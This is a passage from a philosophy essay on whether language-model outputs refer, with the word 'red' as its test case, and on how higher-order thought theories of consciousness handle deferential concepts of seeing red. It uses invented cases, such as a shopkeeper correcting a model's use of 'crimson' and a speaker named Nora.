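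Koch's conclusion covers proper names and what he calls paradigm terms, which apply to whatever is of the same kind as certain samples in the actual world. "Water", for example, applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in our rivers. Paradigm terms include words for natural kinds, such as "tiger" and "electron", and for social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard". He claims only that the words refer, and doesn't argue that a model itself refers to anything by using them.

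Other philosophers have replied to Koch without siding with the skeptics. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. Koch (2025), in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, defends it against Green's alternative, which draws on J. L. Austin. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model's names belong to chains of human communication. He still thinks its outputs can be meaningful and true or false, and his subtitle includes the phrases "design intention" and "derivative reference".

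### Water, oxygen and crimson

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history can't explain by itself what the word refers to. He thinks a good explanation has to cite something that makes a difference. If John has paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and his friends don't, we can explain this by saying that only John had untreated syphilis. The history of the word "water" on Earth can similarly explain why it refers to H2O and not to XYZ, since only H2O is part of that history. But it can't explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was also present wherever people used "water" for H2O.

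Chemists distinguish water from oxygen, but deferring to them may not settle what "water" refers to, because their own use of the word varies. They ask for glasses of impure water, and even in the laboratory they use the word more or less strictly depending on the experiment. Ostertag doubts that someone who explains reference by history alone can say which of these uses the rest of us defer to.

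The same problem arises for color words. Many of the things that people have called "red" are crimson, and all of them are colored, so their role in the history of the word doesn't explain why it applies to red things rather than only to crimson things or to all colored things. Part of the explanation is that sighted people also call scarlet things red and refuse to call grass red. This suggests that Ostertag has found a gap in the account of how a community gives a word its reference, and that the gap matters less for a newcomer who borrows the word. Luke didn't have to settle whether "Peano" named a man or the man's left arm, because earlier speakers had already settled it. A model's word "red" could likewise inherit its reference from sighted people.

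The model must still borrow the word, and Ostertag points out that Kripke explains borrowing in terms of the speaker's intention. Ostertag accepts that models' outputs could refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference, as Cappelen and Deutsch think. He doubts that either is true.

### Whether meaning requires an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions and beliefs, and that language models have neither.

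Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main examples are ambiguous sentences. In one, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else sees that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that she has still said something false, because she meant the animal. "Seeing red" is also ambiguous, because it can mean being furious. If a model writes that a referee was seeing red, then on their view nothing makes the sentence mean that he was furious rather than that he saw the color red.

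They extend the point to unambiguous words, because any string of letters could mean countless things in other possible languages. A speaker has to connect her words with the conventions of one language, but she needn't think about those conventions to do this. Sita, for example, has two concepts that go with the word "bat", and it is enough that her thought about the animal leads her to speak.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing like this happens in a model. Software first breaks a text into tokens, often only pieces of words, and gives each token a number. The model then represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. Since training rewards only predicting tokens, any implicit intentions a model had would be intentions to predict tokens.

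The claim about "bat" is true only of the model's first step. Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that a model repeatedly updates its representation of a word in light of the context, so "Paris" functions differently in a question about capitals and in a sentence about the Louvre. A model can therefore have different internal states for the two senses of "seeing red", and these can affect what it writes next. This partly meets the requirement that Hattiangadi and Schoubye set for Sita. They could reply that these states distinguish two patterns of text, not anger from color vision. The dispute would then depend on what a model's internal states represent, as Butlin's argument also does.

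The blogger anotherpanacea objects in *Denotation Without Answerability* that one could describe the brain in a similar way. We could describe each step of neurons firing without mentioning intentions, yet people have them. So we can't rule out intentions just by describing a system's small parts, though this doesn't show that models have them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject what they call weak deference, the idea that a word has its usual meaning whenever its user got it by interacting with a community that uses it that way. They cite Kripke's example of someone who learns the name Napoleon from others and gives it to a pet aardvark. Koch can accept the example, because a model doesn't rename things on a whim. A user can ask it to call her aardvark Napoleon for the rest of a conversation, but then her request explains the change. Koch's reply seems adequate for unambiguous words,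 because if the point of intending to use a word as others do is to keep usage continuous, it shouldn't matter that something else does so. It is less clear that training alone settles which sense of an ambiguous phrase a model is using.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on its texts could end up with exactly the same internal settings as one trained on English, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to whether a text makes sense. But a social externalist would expect that two models could be the same inside and still differ in what their words mean, as Putnam and his twin do. If the other community used "red" for the color of grass, its model's word "red" could refer to that color.

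People learn things from chatbots, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by saying that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the text, which gives it what they call ersatz meaning. They accept that a photocopy of a book has real meaning, because the photocopier preserves what the author meant. A model writes new sentences, so there is often no original sentence whose meaning it could preserve. But it might still preserve the meanings of words, and Koch's argument requires only that.

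### Referential profiles

Rhee thinks that both sides rely too much on the picture of a word being attached to a thing. We say that other people are talking about Paris because they can answer questions about it, tell it apart from Paris, Texas, accept corrections and stay on topic. We can't look inside their minds to check whether their words are attached to the city. Rhee calls such a pattern a referential profile. A person's profile also draws on perception, memories and feelings, and it varies between speakers.

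Models have no such memories or feelings, but they train on texts in which people describe and compare the same things and correct one another about them. Rhee proposes that training encodes the regularities in these texts as numerical relations inside the model, which the context then activates. This could give a model its own profile, derived entirely from language, though Rhee doesn't claim that the model would refer to things as people do.

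By this standard, a sighted man, a blind woman and a model could have different profiles for "red". The man can pick out red things by looking. The woman may know what red is used for and how it compares with other colors, and she has spent her life among people who can see it. The model has learned many of the same comparisons and may also be able to give the numerical codes for thousands of shades. All three can classify scarlet as a kind of red and grass as not red.

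Profiles are useful for describing these differences, but they probably don't determine what a word refers to. Luke has almost no profile for Peano, and what he has fits Gödel better. Rhee accepts the externalist account of how a word stays connected to its referent, and appeals to profiles to explain how a speaker or a model uses the word. A profile is therefore closer to a conception than to a concept, though it also includes abilities, such as responding to correction.

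### Applying the dispute to "red" and "seeing red"

Baggio and Murphy object that Mandelkern and Linzen's examples are names and words for natural kinds, and may not tell us about words in general. "Red" is neither a name nor a natural kind word, but it fits Koch's description of a paradigm term fairly well. People can teach it by pointing to samples, and it applies to whatever is the same color as the samples. Which shades count as the same color depends partly on human eyes and on where English speakers draw the line between red and orange. This shouldn't exclude "red" if Koch is right to include "money", which depends on people even more. So if a model's word "water" refers to water, its word "red" very likely refers to red.

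Taken literally, the phrase "seeing red" refers to whatever state its two words pick out together, even though nobody can hold up a sample of that state. If a model's words "see" and "red" both refer, its phrase refers to the state people are normally in when they look at a ripe tomato. It is less certain that "see" refers than that "red" does, because people may learn "see" partly from their own experience. But a blind child learns the word from other people, and few philosophers would deny that her word refers to seeing.

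The same reasoning applies to "what it is like to see red", as long as people use the phrase in Chalmers's community sense. A model could inherit that use. Neither a model nor a blind woman could inherit a concept that people can get only by having the experience, but both might still refer to the experience itself. This reasoning covers only a model's words about human beings, not whether it could apply them to any state of its own.

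### Correcting a model about "crimson"

Suppose a shopkeeper asks a text-only model to write labels for some scarves. She describes one as pale pink, and the model suggests "Crimson silk scarf". She tells it that crimson is a deep red. The model apologizes and suggests "Blush silk scarf" instead.

This correction concerns the word, not the scarf, because the shopkeeper had already told the model the scarf's color.

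The apology shows very little, since training on feedback encourages polite answers to complaints. The model's later behavior is better evidence. Suppose she describes another scarf as the color of dark cherries, and the model suggests calling it crimson. When she asks it to check the labels it wrote earlier, it finds a pale pink hat it had called crimson and changes that label too. It is treating its earlier use as a mistake, as Burge's patient did.

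Then she tells the model that crimson is a shade of green. If it agrees, it is just giving in to her, like Engelhardt's doctor with the stubborn patient, and its response to the first correction looks less like deference to English speakers. If it replies that people use "crimson" for a deep red, but that it will use the word for her green scarves if she wants a private code, it is distinguishing what the word means from what one user wants it to mean.

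The next morning she starts a new conversation, and the model calls a pale pink glove crimson. Koch notes that most current models don't add what users write to their training data, so anything a model learns about a word in a chat stays in that chat. Some systems store notes from earlier conversations, which would help the model retain the correction. But even without such notes, the mistake wouldn't show that the model had failed to defer the day before. A man with severe amnesia might defer to the same correction every morning, even though he forgets it by the next.

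Changes during training last longer. In the first stage, the training process compares the model's predictions with the words that people wrote, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. If the model kept predicting "pale" after "crimson", texts about deep crimson curtains would gradually change that. This brings its use of the word into line with other people's, but it would also learn any mistake that enough writers shared. The process is also more like a child gradually picking up a word than like the patient responding to his doctor. Human feedback is closer to correction, since someone could give the label "Crimson silk scarf" a low rating because the scarf is pink. But the training process could receive the same rating because the writing was dull.

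The best evidence that a model defers would therefore be that it consistently accepts good corrections, applies them to new cases and resists bad ones. If deferring is just a disposition to respond to correction this way, a text-only model can do it. If deferring requires intending to use a word as others do, this behavior is some evidence of that intention, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the model is only continuing the conversation in a likely way.

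### A word that refers to red and a concept of red

The word "red" in a printed novel refers to red even though the novel has no concepts, and the same could be true of the word "red" in a model's output. The arguments by Mandelkern and Linzen and by Koch support only the conclusion that the model's word refers. Koch reaches this conclusion while assuming that models have no thoughts at all.

To have a concept of red, a model must also be able to think with it. On Butlin's account, it needs internal states whose function is to carry information about red things. It must also be able to combine these states freely with others, so that it can represent both a red scarf with a green hat and a green scarf with a red hat. The model in the shop plausibly does something like this when it works out which labels to change. But that depends on whether it has the job of getting the labels right and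 on how it does that job, which we can't tell from its answers alone.

If a model has concepts, the three views about blind people apply to it. By Ball's argument, the model could have SEEING RED by deference, and Alter would add that it hadn't mastered the concept. Those who think the full concept requires the experience would grant the model at most a concept of the state that red things cause in people. A model with no concepts isn't a test of any of these views, since all three are about thinkers.

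The text-only model is now a limiting case, since leading models also take images. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "large language model" broadly enough to include systems that process them. Given a photograph of the scarf, such a model could detect that it was pink without relying on the shopkeeper's description. It would still have learned from people which shades to call crimson, as a sighted child does. Sorting every scarf correctly would show that the model could detect red, but would not settle whether it was ever in the state of seeing red or whether there was anything it was like for the model to be in that state.

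## What higher-order thought theory requires of a concept of seeing red

When a woman blind from birth says that ripe tomatoes make people see red, she uses the concept of seeing red to think about other people. Sighted people can also use it to think about themselves. According to higher-order thought theory, they do this whenever they consciously see something red, though they rarely notice. The American philosopher David Rosenthal has defended the theory since 1986. If he is right, concepts of experience help to determine what people's experiences are like, as well as letting people talk and reason about them.

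### Seeing red without being aware of it

People sometimes see things without consciously seeing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* gives David Armstrong's example of a driver who "comes to" after daydreaming at the wheel. He wasn't aware of much of the road, but he must have been seeing it or he would have crashed. Rosenthal's *Qualities and Consciousness* (2023) cites experiments in which people guessed the colors of masked stimuli with more than 80% accuracy, although they reported not seeing the stimuli. Someone in such an experiment may be in the state of seeing red, but there is nothing it is like for her to be in it.

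On Rosenthal's view, she lacks any awareness of being in that state. Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, starts by observing that nobody would call a mental state conscious if the person in it were wholly unaware of it. So a state is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of being in it, which philosophers call the transitivity principle. Rosenthal regards this principle as common sense and thinks a theory should explain what the awareness consists in.

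Fred Dretske doubted the principle. Suppose someone looks carefully at two pictures that are identical except that one has an extra spot. She may consciously see the spot and still not notice any difference between the pictures. The usual reply is that she is aware of seeing the spot, which is all the principle requires, even though she is unaware that the spot makes the pictures different.

### The thought that one is seeing red

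On Rosenthal's theory, a person who consciously sees a tomato is in two mental states. One is the visual state, called the target state. The other is a higher-order thought that she is in the target state. She could express this thought by saying "I see red." The thought must meet several conditions.

The higher-order thought must actually occur, though Peter Carruthers has defended a rival version on which the visual state need only be available to cause such a thought. The thought must also assert that the person is seeing red. Berger and Brown point out in *Rosenthal's Representationalism* that someone who merely wonders whether she is seeing red does not thereby become aware of seeing it.

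The higher-order thought is usually not conscious itself. If it had to be, she would need a third state to make her aware of the thought, a fourth to make her aware of the third, and so on. She does sometimes have a further thought about her higher-order thought, and Rosenthal takes this to be introspection.

Finally, the thought must not seem to her to rest on inference. A man might conclude from sessions with his psychiatrist that he wants to kill his boss, but this would not make the desire conscious. Similarly, if a woman who isn't aware of seeing anything learns from a brain scan that she is seeing red, her seeing will remain unconscious, because she knows that she inferred this from the scan. Rosenthal excludes only inferences that the person is aware of making. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man unconsciously notices the spring in his step and unconsciously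 infers that he is cheerful. Rosenthal accepts that this could make his cheerfulness conscious, though other defenders of the theory could reject that.

This condition concerns how a person comes to think that she is seeing red, not how she got the concept. Someone who learned the word "arthritis" from other people can feel an ache in his wrist and think, without any reasoning, that his arthritis is back. So the condition does not by itself exclude deferential concepts.

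### Why concepts matter so much on this theory

Rosenthal claims that what it is like for a person to be in a state depends on how her higher-order thought represents the state. On this view, to use Berger and Brown's example, the thoughts "I see red" and "I see crimson" result in different experiences.

Karen Neander and Joseph Levine asked what would happen if someone's visual state had the quality typical of seeing red but she thought she was seeing green. Rosenthal answers that for her it would be like seeing green, and she would sincerely say that she saw green. Her visual state would still affect her in other ways, for instance by priming her to respond to red things. He also allows that such a thought could occur without any visual state.

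Rosenthal thinks that such mismatches really happen. John Grimes changed pictures while viewers' eyes were moving, when almost no information from the eye reaches the visual cortex. In one case, 18% of viewers missed a conspicuous change from green to red in the middle of the picture. Their visual systems must have registered red afterwards, but Rosenthal argues that they still seemed to themselves to be seeing green. In a 2022 replication, some participants who missed a change reported still seeing the earlier item. This supports him, although they might have said so because they remembered the earlier item and assumed that nothing had changed.

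Most theories of consciousness can explain the difference between what it is like to see red and what it is like to see green by a difference between the two visual states. Rosenthal has to explain it by a difference between two thoughts and, since thoughts are made up of concepts, between the concepts in them. On his theory, a person who could think only that she was seeing some color would not have the experience that other people have when they look at a tomato, even if her eyes and visual cortex worked perfectly.

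Rosenthal supports this with cases in which learning new concepts seems to change people's experience. Wine may taste different after a course in wine tasting, and someone who studies classical music may hear the oboes and clarinets as distinct for the first time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that OAKY is a concept of a quality of the wine and OBOE a concept of a kind of sound, so neither is a concept of an experience. The objection is serious because the new concepts may have changed how people perceive the wine or music, rather than how they think about their perceptions.

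The theory also seems to require more concepts than people have. People can tell apart many more shades of red than they have separate concepts for, and these shades differ in what it is like to see them. Rosenthal's solution, which comes from his theory of mental qualities, is that a thought can identify the experience of a shade by how it compares with other experiences.

### Mapping colors by just noticeable differences

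A brown dog has a color, and a person's visual perception of it has a mental quality that corresponds to that color. In *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, Berger and Rosenthal (2025) distinguish the two, since the dog would still be brown if nobody were looking at it. They also distinguish physical red, which belongs to tomatoes, from what Rosenthal calls mental red, which belongs to states of seeing red and enables people to tell red things from things of other colors.

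Mental red also differs from the concept RED. As Berger and Brown explain, the concept can combine with others to form the thought that a scarf is not red. Mental red can represent red as present, even when nothing red is there, but it can't represent red as absent. No one can infer anything from mental red alone, either. So having a state with this quality isn't enough to have a concept of that state.

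Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, describes how one could identify someone's mental qualities without asking her what her experiences are like. His method uses just noticeable differences. Two stimuli are just noticeably different for a person at a given time if she can tell them apart but could not if they were physically any closer. Because people's performance varies, experimenters usually count her as telling two stimuli apart if she does so on a certain proportion of trials, sometimes 50% and sometimes more.

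For colors, the method would work like this:

1. Start with any color sample, and change it physically until the person can just tell the new sample from the old one.
2. Do the same from the new sample, and continue outward in every direction in which samples can vary.
3. Stop in a given direction when a further change produces something she can't perceive at all, which marks an edge of the map.
4. Place each sample on the map beside the samples that are just noticeably different from it.
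5. Draw a matching map of her mental qualities, since she can tell two samples apart only if they produce states with different mental qualities.

The last map is her quality space for color, with the dimensions hue, saturation and brightness. Each mental quality is the one that enables her to tell a particular sample from its nearest neighbors. The fewer just noticeable differences there are between two samples, the more alike the corresponding qualities are. If there are fewer between red and orange than between red and green, mental red is more like mental orange than like mental green.

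Building a map this way would take far too long, so researchers use multidimensional scaling, the technique that produced the color maps of blind and sighted people's similarity ratings. Rosenthal accepts it as a shortcut but doubts that judgments of similarity are a good foundation. People agree that orange is more like red than like green, but it is unclear whether red is more like turquoise or forest green. Counting just noticeable differences would at least give that question a definite meaning.

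A blind person can take part in a study that asks whether red is more like orange or blue, because she can answer from what she has heard, but not in one that asks her to tell two color samples apart by looking. Her similarity ratings may therefore reproduce part of a sighted person's map, but on Rosenthal's theory they are not evidence that she has any of the mental qualities on it.

### Qualities that differ more finely than experiences

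If mental qualities depend on what people can tell apart, two mental qualities might differ even when the person isn't aware of any difference. Rosenthal finds evidence for this in an experiment by Diana Raffman. She showed people pairs of color patches that were either identical or differed too little for them to notice. When they judged two patches to be the same, a disk appeared in the hue of one of them, chosen at random, and they adjusted it to match the patches. As the patches moved to longer wavelengths, people's settings of the disk also moved, more or less systematically, to longer wavelengths, although they had judged the patches within each pair to be the same.

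Rosenthal concludes that their visual states differed in mental quality in ways that made no difference to what it was like for them. A critic could say that only nonmental brain processes registered the small differences. Rosenthal replies that if such processes could explain this matching, they could explain conscious discrimination too, and conscious qualities would then do nothing. This reply isn't conclusive, since nonmental processes might register the finest differences while conscious qualities help with the rest.

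It is also unclear whether a quality's place on the map always identifies it. Rosenthal argues that if the map had two halves that mirrored each other, the corresponding qualities would have all the same relations and so would be the same quality. But a creature that saw only ten shades of gray, in equal steps from black to white, would have a map that was the same from either end. It could still easily tell black from white, because nine steps separate them. Two such creatures could have opposite experiences of black and white with identical maps.

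Rosenthal's better answer for actual color vision is that the quality space of every known sense is asymmetrical. If so, swapping someone's experiences of red and green would change how many steps separated each from its neighbors, and tests could detect the swap. This would remove the worry that people who use "red" the same way might differ undetectably in what seeing red is like for them. But the argument assumes that the ability to tell stimuli apart determines what experiences are like, which Block doesn't accept.

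### "Redder than that, closer to orange"

Rosenthal joins his two theories by proposing that a higher-order thought represents its target state by that state's relative location in the quality space. Someone looking at two red scarves might have a thought that represents her experience of one as redder than her experience of the other, or as closer to orange. With a modest number of color concepts and a few comparisons, she can have thoughts about a very large number of shades.

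Rosenthal points out that people often can't tell two very similar shades apart when they see them one after the other, but easily can when they see them side by side. He takes this to show that people are aware of their mental qualities by comparison, and so in less detail when there is nothing to compare them with. The effect fits his theory, but it might also be due to people's poor memory for exact shades.

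People can compare a color experience with another that they are having at the time, as in "redder than that", or with the experience that a familiar object causes. In Rosenthal's example, what it is like for someone may be closer to seeing the yellow of a lemon than the yellow of a canary. A blind woman can't make the first sort of comparison between colors, because she has no color experience to pick out as "that". But she can easily think of the experience that lemons cause in people who see them.

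Rosenthal doubts that we can describe what an experience is like except by saying what the person seems to be perceiving. On his account, what it is like for someone is red when they have the type of experience that seeing a red object typically elicits. This is very close to Chalmers's community relational concept, which a blind person can have. So Rosenthal's theory needs a descriptive concept of seeing red, but that concept need not contain the experience or a sample of it.

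Rosenthal can avoid circularity in these descriptions because the map starts from physical samples. Red is near orange, orange is between red and yellow, and yellow is beyond orange, but the thought that an experience is like seeing a tomato connects the description to something other than these relations among colors.

Concepts of this kind don't have to come from language. Chimpanzees and pigeons can both miss changes in what they see, and Rosenthal suggests using this to test whether animals perceive consciously. If an animal missed a change but other tests showed that its visual system had registered it, the best explanation might be that the animal perceives some things consciously and others unconsciously. Higher-order thought theory would then imply that the animal has thoughts about its own visual states, using concepts it can't have borrowed from a community of speakers. People might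 likewise have simple comparative concepts of their color experiences before they learn any color words.

### Describing red to someone who has not seen it

Rosenthal says that describing what it is like to see red to someone who has never seen it is straightforward if we compare the quality with others. Many philosophers think nobody can do this, but he says it seems impossible only if we try to describe each quality by itself.

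This is convincing when the person has seen similar colors. Someone who has seen scarlet and maroon but not crimson can learn that crimson is a deep, slightly bluish red, and would probably recognize it. Elpidorou's Abby, who has seen blue, green and orange but not red, would find it harder. She can learn that orange lies between yellow and red, but since she has not seen yellow either, she may have only a rough idea of which direction red lies in from orange.

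Mary has even less experience to draw on, because in her room she has seen only black, white and gray, which differ only in brightness. We can tell her that a typical red is darker than a typical yellow, and she can compare both with grays. But nothing she has seen has a hue, so she can't learn how red differs from a green of the same brightness by comparing either with what she has seen.

Rosenthal's own theory suggests a limit for someone blind from birth, who has no color experience at all. He argues that just noticeable differences never connect one sense with another. If two sounds are similar enough, people can't tell them apart, but no sound is so similar to a color that a slight further change would make them indistinguishable. He proposes defining the senses so that two qualities belong to the same sense only if a series of just noticeable differences connects them. So no such series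 connects red with any sound, smell or texture that a blind woman knows.

She can still learn how the colors are related, and some blind people do. Her other senses can help her understand this sort of structure. She knows what it is for one pitch to lie between two others, so she can understand that orange lies between red and yellow. People may tell her that red is hot or heavy, but these associations don't give red a place in a quality space of sounds or textures.

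So Rosenthal is right that comparisons can give her a true, informative and specific description of mental red. If color space is asymmetrical, the description might even fit only one quality. But his argument doesn't show that the description would enable her to imagine seeing red or to recognize the experience if she had it. He could reply that these are abilities, and that a good description need not provide them, just as a complete description of how to ride a bicycle doesn't enable people to ride one.

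Rosenthal also complains that philosophers who think Mary learns a new fact are evasive about what the fact is. To answer his theory, they have to say what a full comparative description of a quality leaves out. They will probably say that it leaves out which quality has the relations it describes, and that only someone who has had the experience can know this. Rosenthal thinks that being that quality just is having those relations, so on his view there is nothing further to know.

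### Putting the experience into the thought

Some philosophers accept that consciousness requires a higher-order state but deny that this state must describe its target. Sam Coleman developed his quotational theory because he thinks that on Rosenthal's view people are conscious only of how their thoughts represent their visual states, never of the visual states themselves. He compares this to pressing a velvet-covered rabbit up into a sheet of blue velvet. An onlooker sees a rabbit shape only in the sheet, and if the sheet is stiff enough, the shape will remain after someone takes the rabbit away.

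Coleman proposes instead that the higher-order thought contains the visual state itself. The thought has roughly the form "This state is present: '—'", and a visual state with the quality of mental red fills the blank. He borrows a comparison with a bridge that has "under construction" painted on it. The bridge itself takes the place of the words "this bridge", so the painted words don't need to describe it.

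Papineau's original account of phenomenal concepts also put an experience into a gap, but that experience was already conscious. Coleman wants to explain how a visual state becomes conscious. On his theory, a person can see red consciously without the concept SEEING RED. She needs only the frame, which is the same whether she is seeing red or green, because the visual state supplies the whole difference.

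The frame also can't misrepresent what fills it, and an empty frame is not a complete thought, so it produces no experience. This makes the theory simpler than Rosenthal's but makes Grimes's result harder to explain. If viewers' visual states were of red and they still consciously saw green, the visual state in the frame can't have been the one that the new picture caused. Coleman could say that an earlier visual state lingered, or that the viewers saw red and wrongly believed that they were still seeing green. He allows for such mistakes, since on his theory people can misdescribe an experience once they think about it. Rosenthal denies that anyone has explained mental quotation in a way that would solve the problem. He also thinks that Coleman's complaint assumes that visual states must themselves contribute to how things appear, which higher-order thought theory denies.

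### Pointing to the experience

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau defends a different view, on which the higher-order state merely points to a sensory state. The brain has to work out whether activity in its visual areas reflects the world at that moment or comes from imagination or random noise. On Lau's account, a higher-order process does this, and a visual state becomes conscious when the process marks it as a reliable guide to what is there. The process has to pick out the right state, but it doesn't need to repeat what that state represents, just as an index can direct a reader to page 40 without describing what is on it.

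A pointer could pick out a state of seeing red or a state of seeing green in the same way. So Lau's view, like Coleman's, doesn't require a descriptive concept of seeing red. A person would need such a concept to tell someone what she was seeing or to wonder whether other people's experiences were like hers, but she could consciously see red without it.

Rosenthal describes Lau's account as one on which the brain implements higher-order awareness by something like an inner sense. He objects that consciousness is a psychological phenomenon and needs a psychological explanation. This objection doesn't seem decisive, because telling perception from imagination is a psychological task, even if Lau describes how the brain carries it out. The pointer view has more trouble with Rosenthal's claim that "I see red" and "I see crimson" bring about different experiences of the same scarf. If the higher-order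 state merely points, learning the concept CRIMSON could change what seeing the scarf is like only by first changing the visual state.

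## Whether a deferential concept can fix how one's own state appears

Rosenthal holds that what it is like for a person to see a tomato depends on the concepts in her higher-order thought about her visual state. Burge, in a separate debate, holds that which concepts a person has can depend on how other people talk. Together, these claims raise a difficulty, because they seem to imply that what it is like for her to see a tomato can depend on how other people talk.

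### Identical brains in different communities

Burge's argument about arthritis holds the patient's experience fixed and changes only his thoughts. In *Externalism Re-Formulated*, McGinn describes externalist arguments in general the same way. Things seem the same to speakers on Earth and on Twin Earth, and the question is whether they must therefore mean the same.

Higher-order thought theory makes it harder to hold experience fixed. If how things seem to a person consists in her having certain thoughts, we cannot change the contents of those thoughts and stipulate that everything still seems the same to her.

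Burge's patient illustrates the problem if the theory applies to thinking as well as to seeing. Brown and Mandik (2012), in *On Whether the Higher-Order Thought Theory of Consciousness Entails Cognitive Phenomenology*, argue that it does. They say that on Rosenthal's theory, consciously thinking one thing must feel different from consciously thinking another, because the higher-order thoughts differ in content. Burge's patient consciously thinks that he has arthritis in his thigh, so on this theory he has a higher-order thought about thinking that. The patient in the imagined community has a higher-order thought with a different content. What it is like for the two men to worry about their thighs should then differ, although Burge stipulated that their experience is the same and their brains are too.

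For seeing red, the theory's defenders face a dilemma:

- If a community helps to fix the content of a higher-order thought, two people with identical brains could differ in what it is like for them to see the same scarf, just because their neighbors use "red" differently.
- If only what is in the thinker's head matters, the two people don't differ, but then deferring to others about SEEING RED adds nothing to how her own seeing appears to her.

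Berger and Brown come close to this question when they classify Rosenthal's theory as narrow, meaning that what is inside a person determines the contents that matter to her experience. They reason that a suitable higher-order thought is enough for an experience, so two people with the same higher-order thoughts must have the same experiences. This shows that, on the theory, the experience doesn't depend on the visual state the thought is about. But the experience could still depend on the community, because if Burge is right, two people with identical brains might have different higher-order thoughts.

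One could avoid the dilemma by denying that higher-order thoughts contain the public concept RED. Rosenthal thinks the word "red" has two meanings, one for the color of tomatoes and one for the mental quality of experiences, and people might defer only about the first. In *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, Alex Byrne argues that there is no second meaning. He thinks "red experience" is a philosopher's idiom, like "red tape", whose meaning nobody could work out from its parts. He also points out that people can say an afterimage is exactly the same shade of red as a tomato. If "red" meant different things in the two cases, this comparison should sound odd, just as it sounds odd to say that you and a low-carb diet are both healthy. If he is right, a woman who thinks she sees red is using the ordinary concept of the color, and any deference in that concept carries over to her thought about her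 own state.

### Twenty hues from red to orange

An invented example illustrates the dilemma. Twenty color samples lie in a row, from a deep red at 1 to a clear orange at 20, each just noticeably different from the next. People in the community call samples 1 to 8 "red" and the rest "orange". Nora can tell the samples apart as well as anyone, but she calls 1 to 11 "red". By chance nobody has ever corrected her, though she would accept correction. She looks at sample 10, which puts her in the visual state that normally goes with that sample, and she has a higher-order thought that she would express by saying "I see red."

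How this thought represents her visual state depends on what determines the thought's content. In the case in the last row of the table, samples 9 and 11 are also in view, and Nora thinks of her experience as lying between her experiences of those two.

| What settles the content | Samples the thought covers | Is it true of her state? | What seeing sample 10 is like for her, on Rosenthal's theory |
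|---|---|---|---|
| Her community's usage | 1 to 8 | No | Like seeing one of samples 1 to 8 |
| Her own usage | 1 to 11 | Yes | Like seeing one of samples 1 to 11 |
| Comparison with neighboring samples | 10 only | Yes | Like seeing a shade between 9 and 11 |

By her community's usage, Nora is wrong about her own state. She is seeing what her neighbors call orange, but it appears to her as if she were seeing something they call red.

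Now suppose that Nora's neighbors call samples 1 to 11 "red" and nothing else is different. Her brain is the same, the same light has reached her eyes, and she has heard the same words, since nobody ever mentioned samples 9 to 11 in her presence. Her own usage and comparisons cover the same samples as before. But by her community's usage, her thought now covers samples 1 to 11 and is true. So if usage settles the content of the thought, and the content settles what seeing sample 10 is like for Nora, then what it is like differs between the two communities.

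The difference is small, because the two ranges overlap, and it is hard to say what it would consist of. It couldn't be much larger for someone with normal vision, because if Nora's neighbors used "red" for the color of grass, she would have found out long ago. Other people's usage could therefore affect how colors appear to her only near the borders between color words. This limit doesn't apply to someone who has never seen colors.

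### Accepting that the community shapes experience

A defender of the theory could accept that what it is like to see sample 10 depends on Nora's neighbors. Berger and Brown note that most philosophers who explain experience by what perceptual states represent in the world already take this representing to depend on relations to things outside the person. On such a view, what it is like to see a tomato depends partly on the tomato's color. But the tomato would have that color whatever anyone called it, so making experience depend on vocabulary is a further step.

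This step has odd results when people move. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* discusses a man called Smith who moves from Earth to Twin Earth without knowing it. After some years, his thoughts about "water" come to be about the liquid on Twin Earth. If he then learns that he has moved several times, but not when, he can't tell which liquid he was thinking about a year ago. Suppose that Nora also moves without knowing it, from the first community to the second, and still never hears anyone mention the disputed samples. After some years, what it is like for her to see sample 10 should change slightly. But she would notice nothing, because nothing in her brain would register the change. We can perhaps accept that Smith has lost track of what he was thinking about, but it is much harder to accept that a color could come to look different to Nora when neither she nor anyone who examined her could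 detect it.

Rosenthal has particular reason to reject this result. He calls sincere verbal reports the gold standard for finding out what it is like for someone, and he says introspection can't be wrong about appearances, even when it is wrong about the underlying state. Nora sincerely says "I see red" in both communities. To conclude that she is describing two different appearances, we would have to interpret her words by what her neighbors mean, which she can't learn by introspecting.

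If we ask Nora to sort the samples, she makes the same piles in both communities. This counts against the reply that the change is only in how she classifies the sample, since her thought groups it with samples 1 to 8 in one community and with 1 to 11 in the other.

### Relying on what is in Nora's head

The opposite reply is that Nora's thought has a second content, called narrow content, which doesn't depend on her neighbors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* describes such content as depending only on properties of our bodies, including our brains. Nora's narrow content might come from her own use of "red", or from her whole conception of red. Her public concept would matter when she told someone the color of a scarf or accepted a correction, and the narrow content would determine what seeing the scarf was like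 for her.

This reply keeps both Burge's claim about concepts and the usual assumption that people with identical brains have the same experiences. But it implies that deference does not help explain how Nora's state appears to her. If a friend persuades her that sample 10 is orange, she may say that she was wrong to think she was seeing red. On this reply, she applied the wrong public concept to her state but was right about how it appeared.

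A defender of higher-order thought theory who gives this reply also needs a way to identify which parts of a conception affect experience. Suppose Nora believes that bulls hate red. If she learned that bulls can't tell red from green, her conception of red would change, but presumably tomatoes would look the same to her. Werner argues in *Character (Alone) Doesn't Count* that two people's experiences can be intrinsically identical even though they don't share narrow content. If so, some differences in narrow content don't affect experience.

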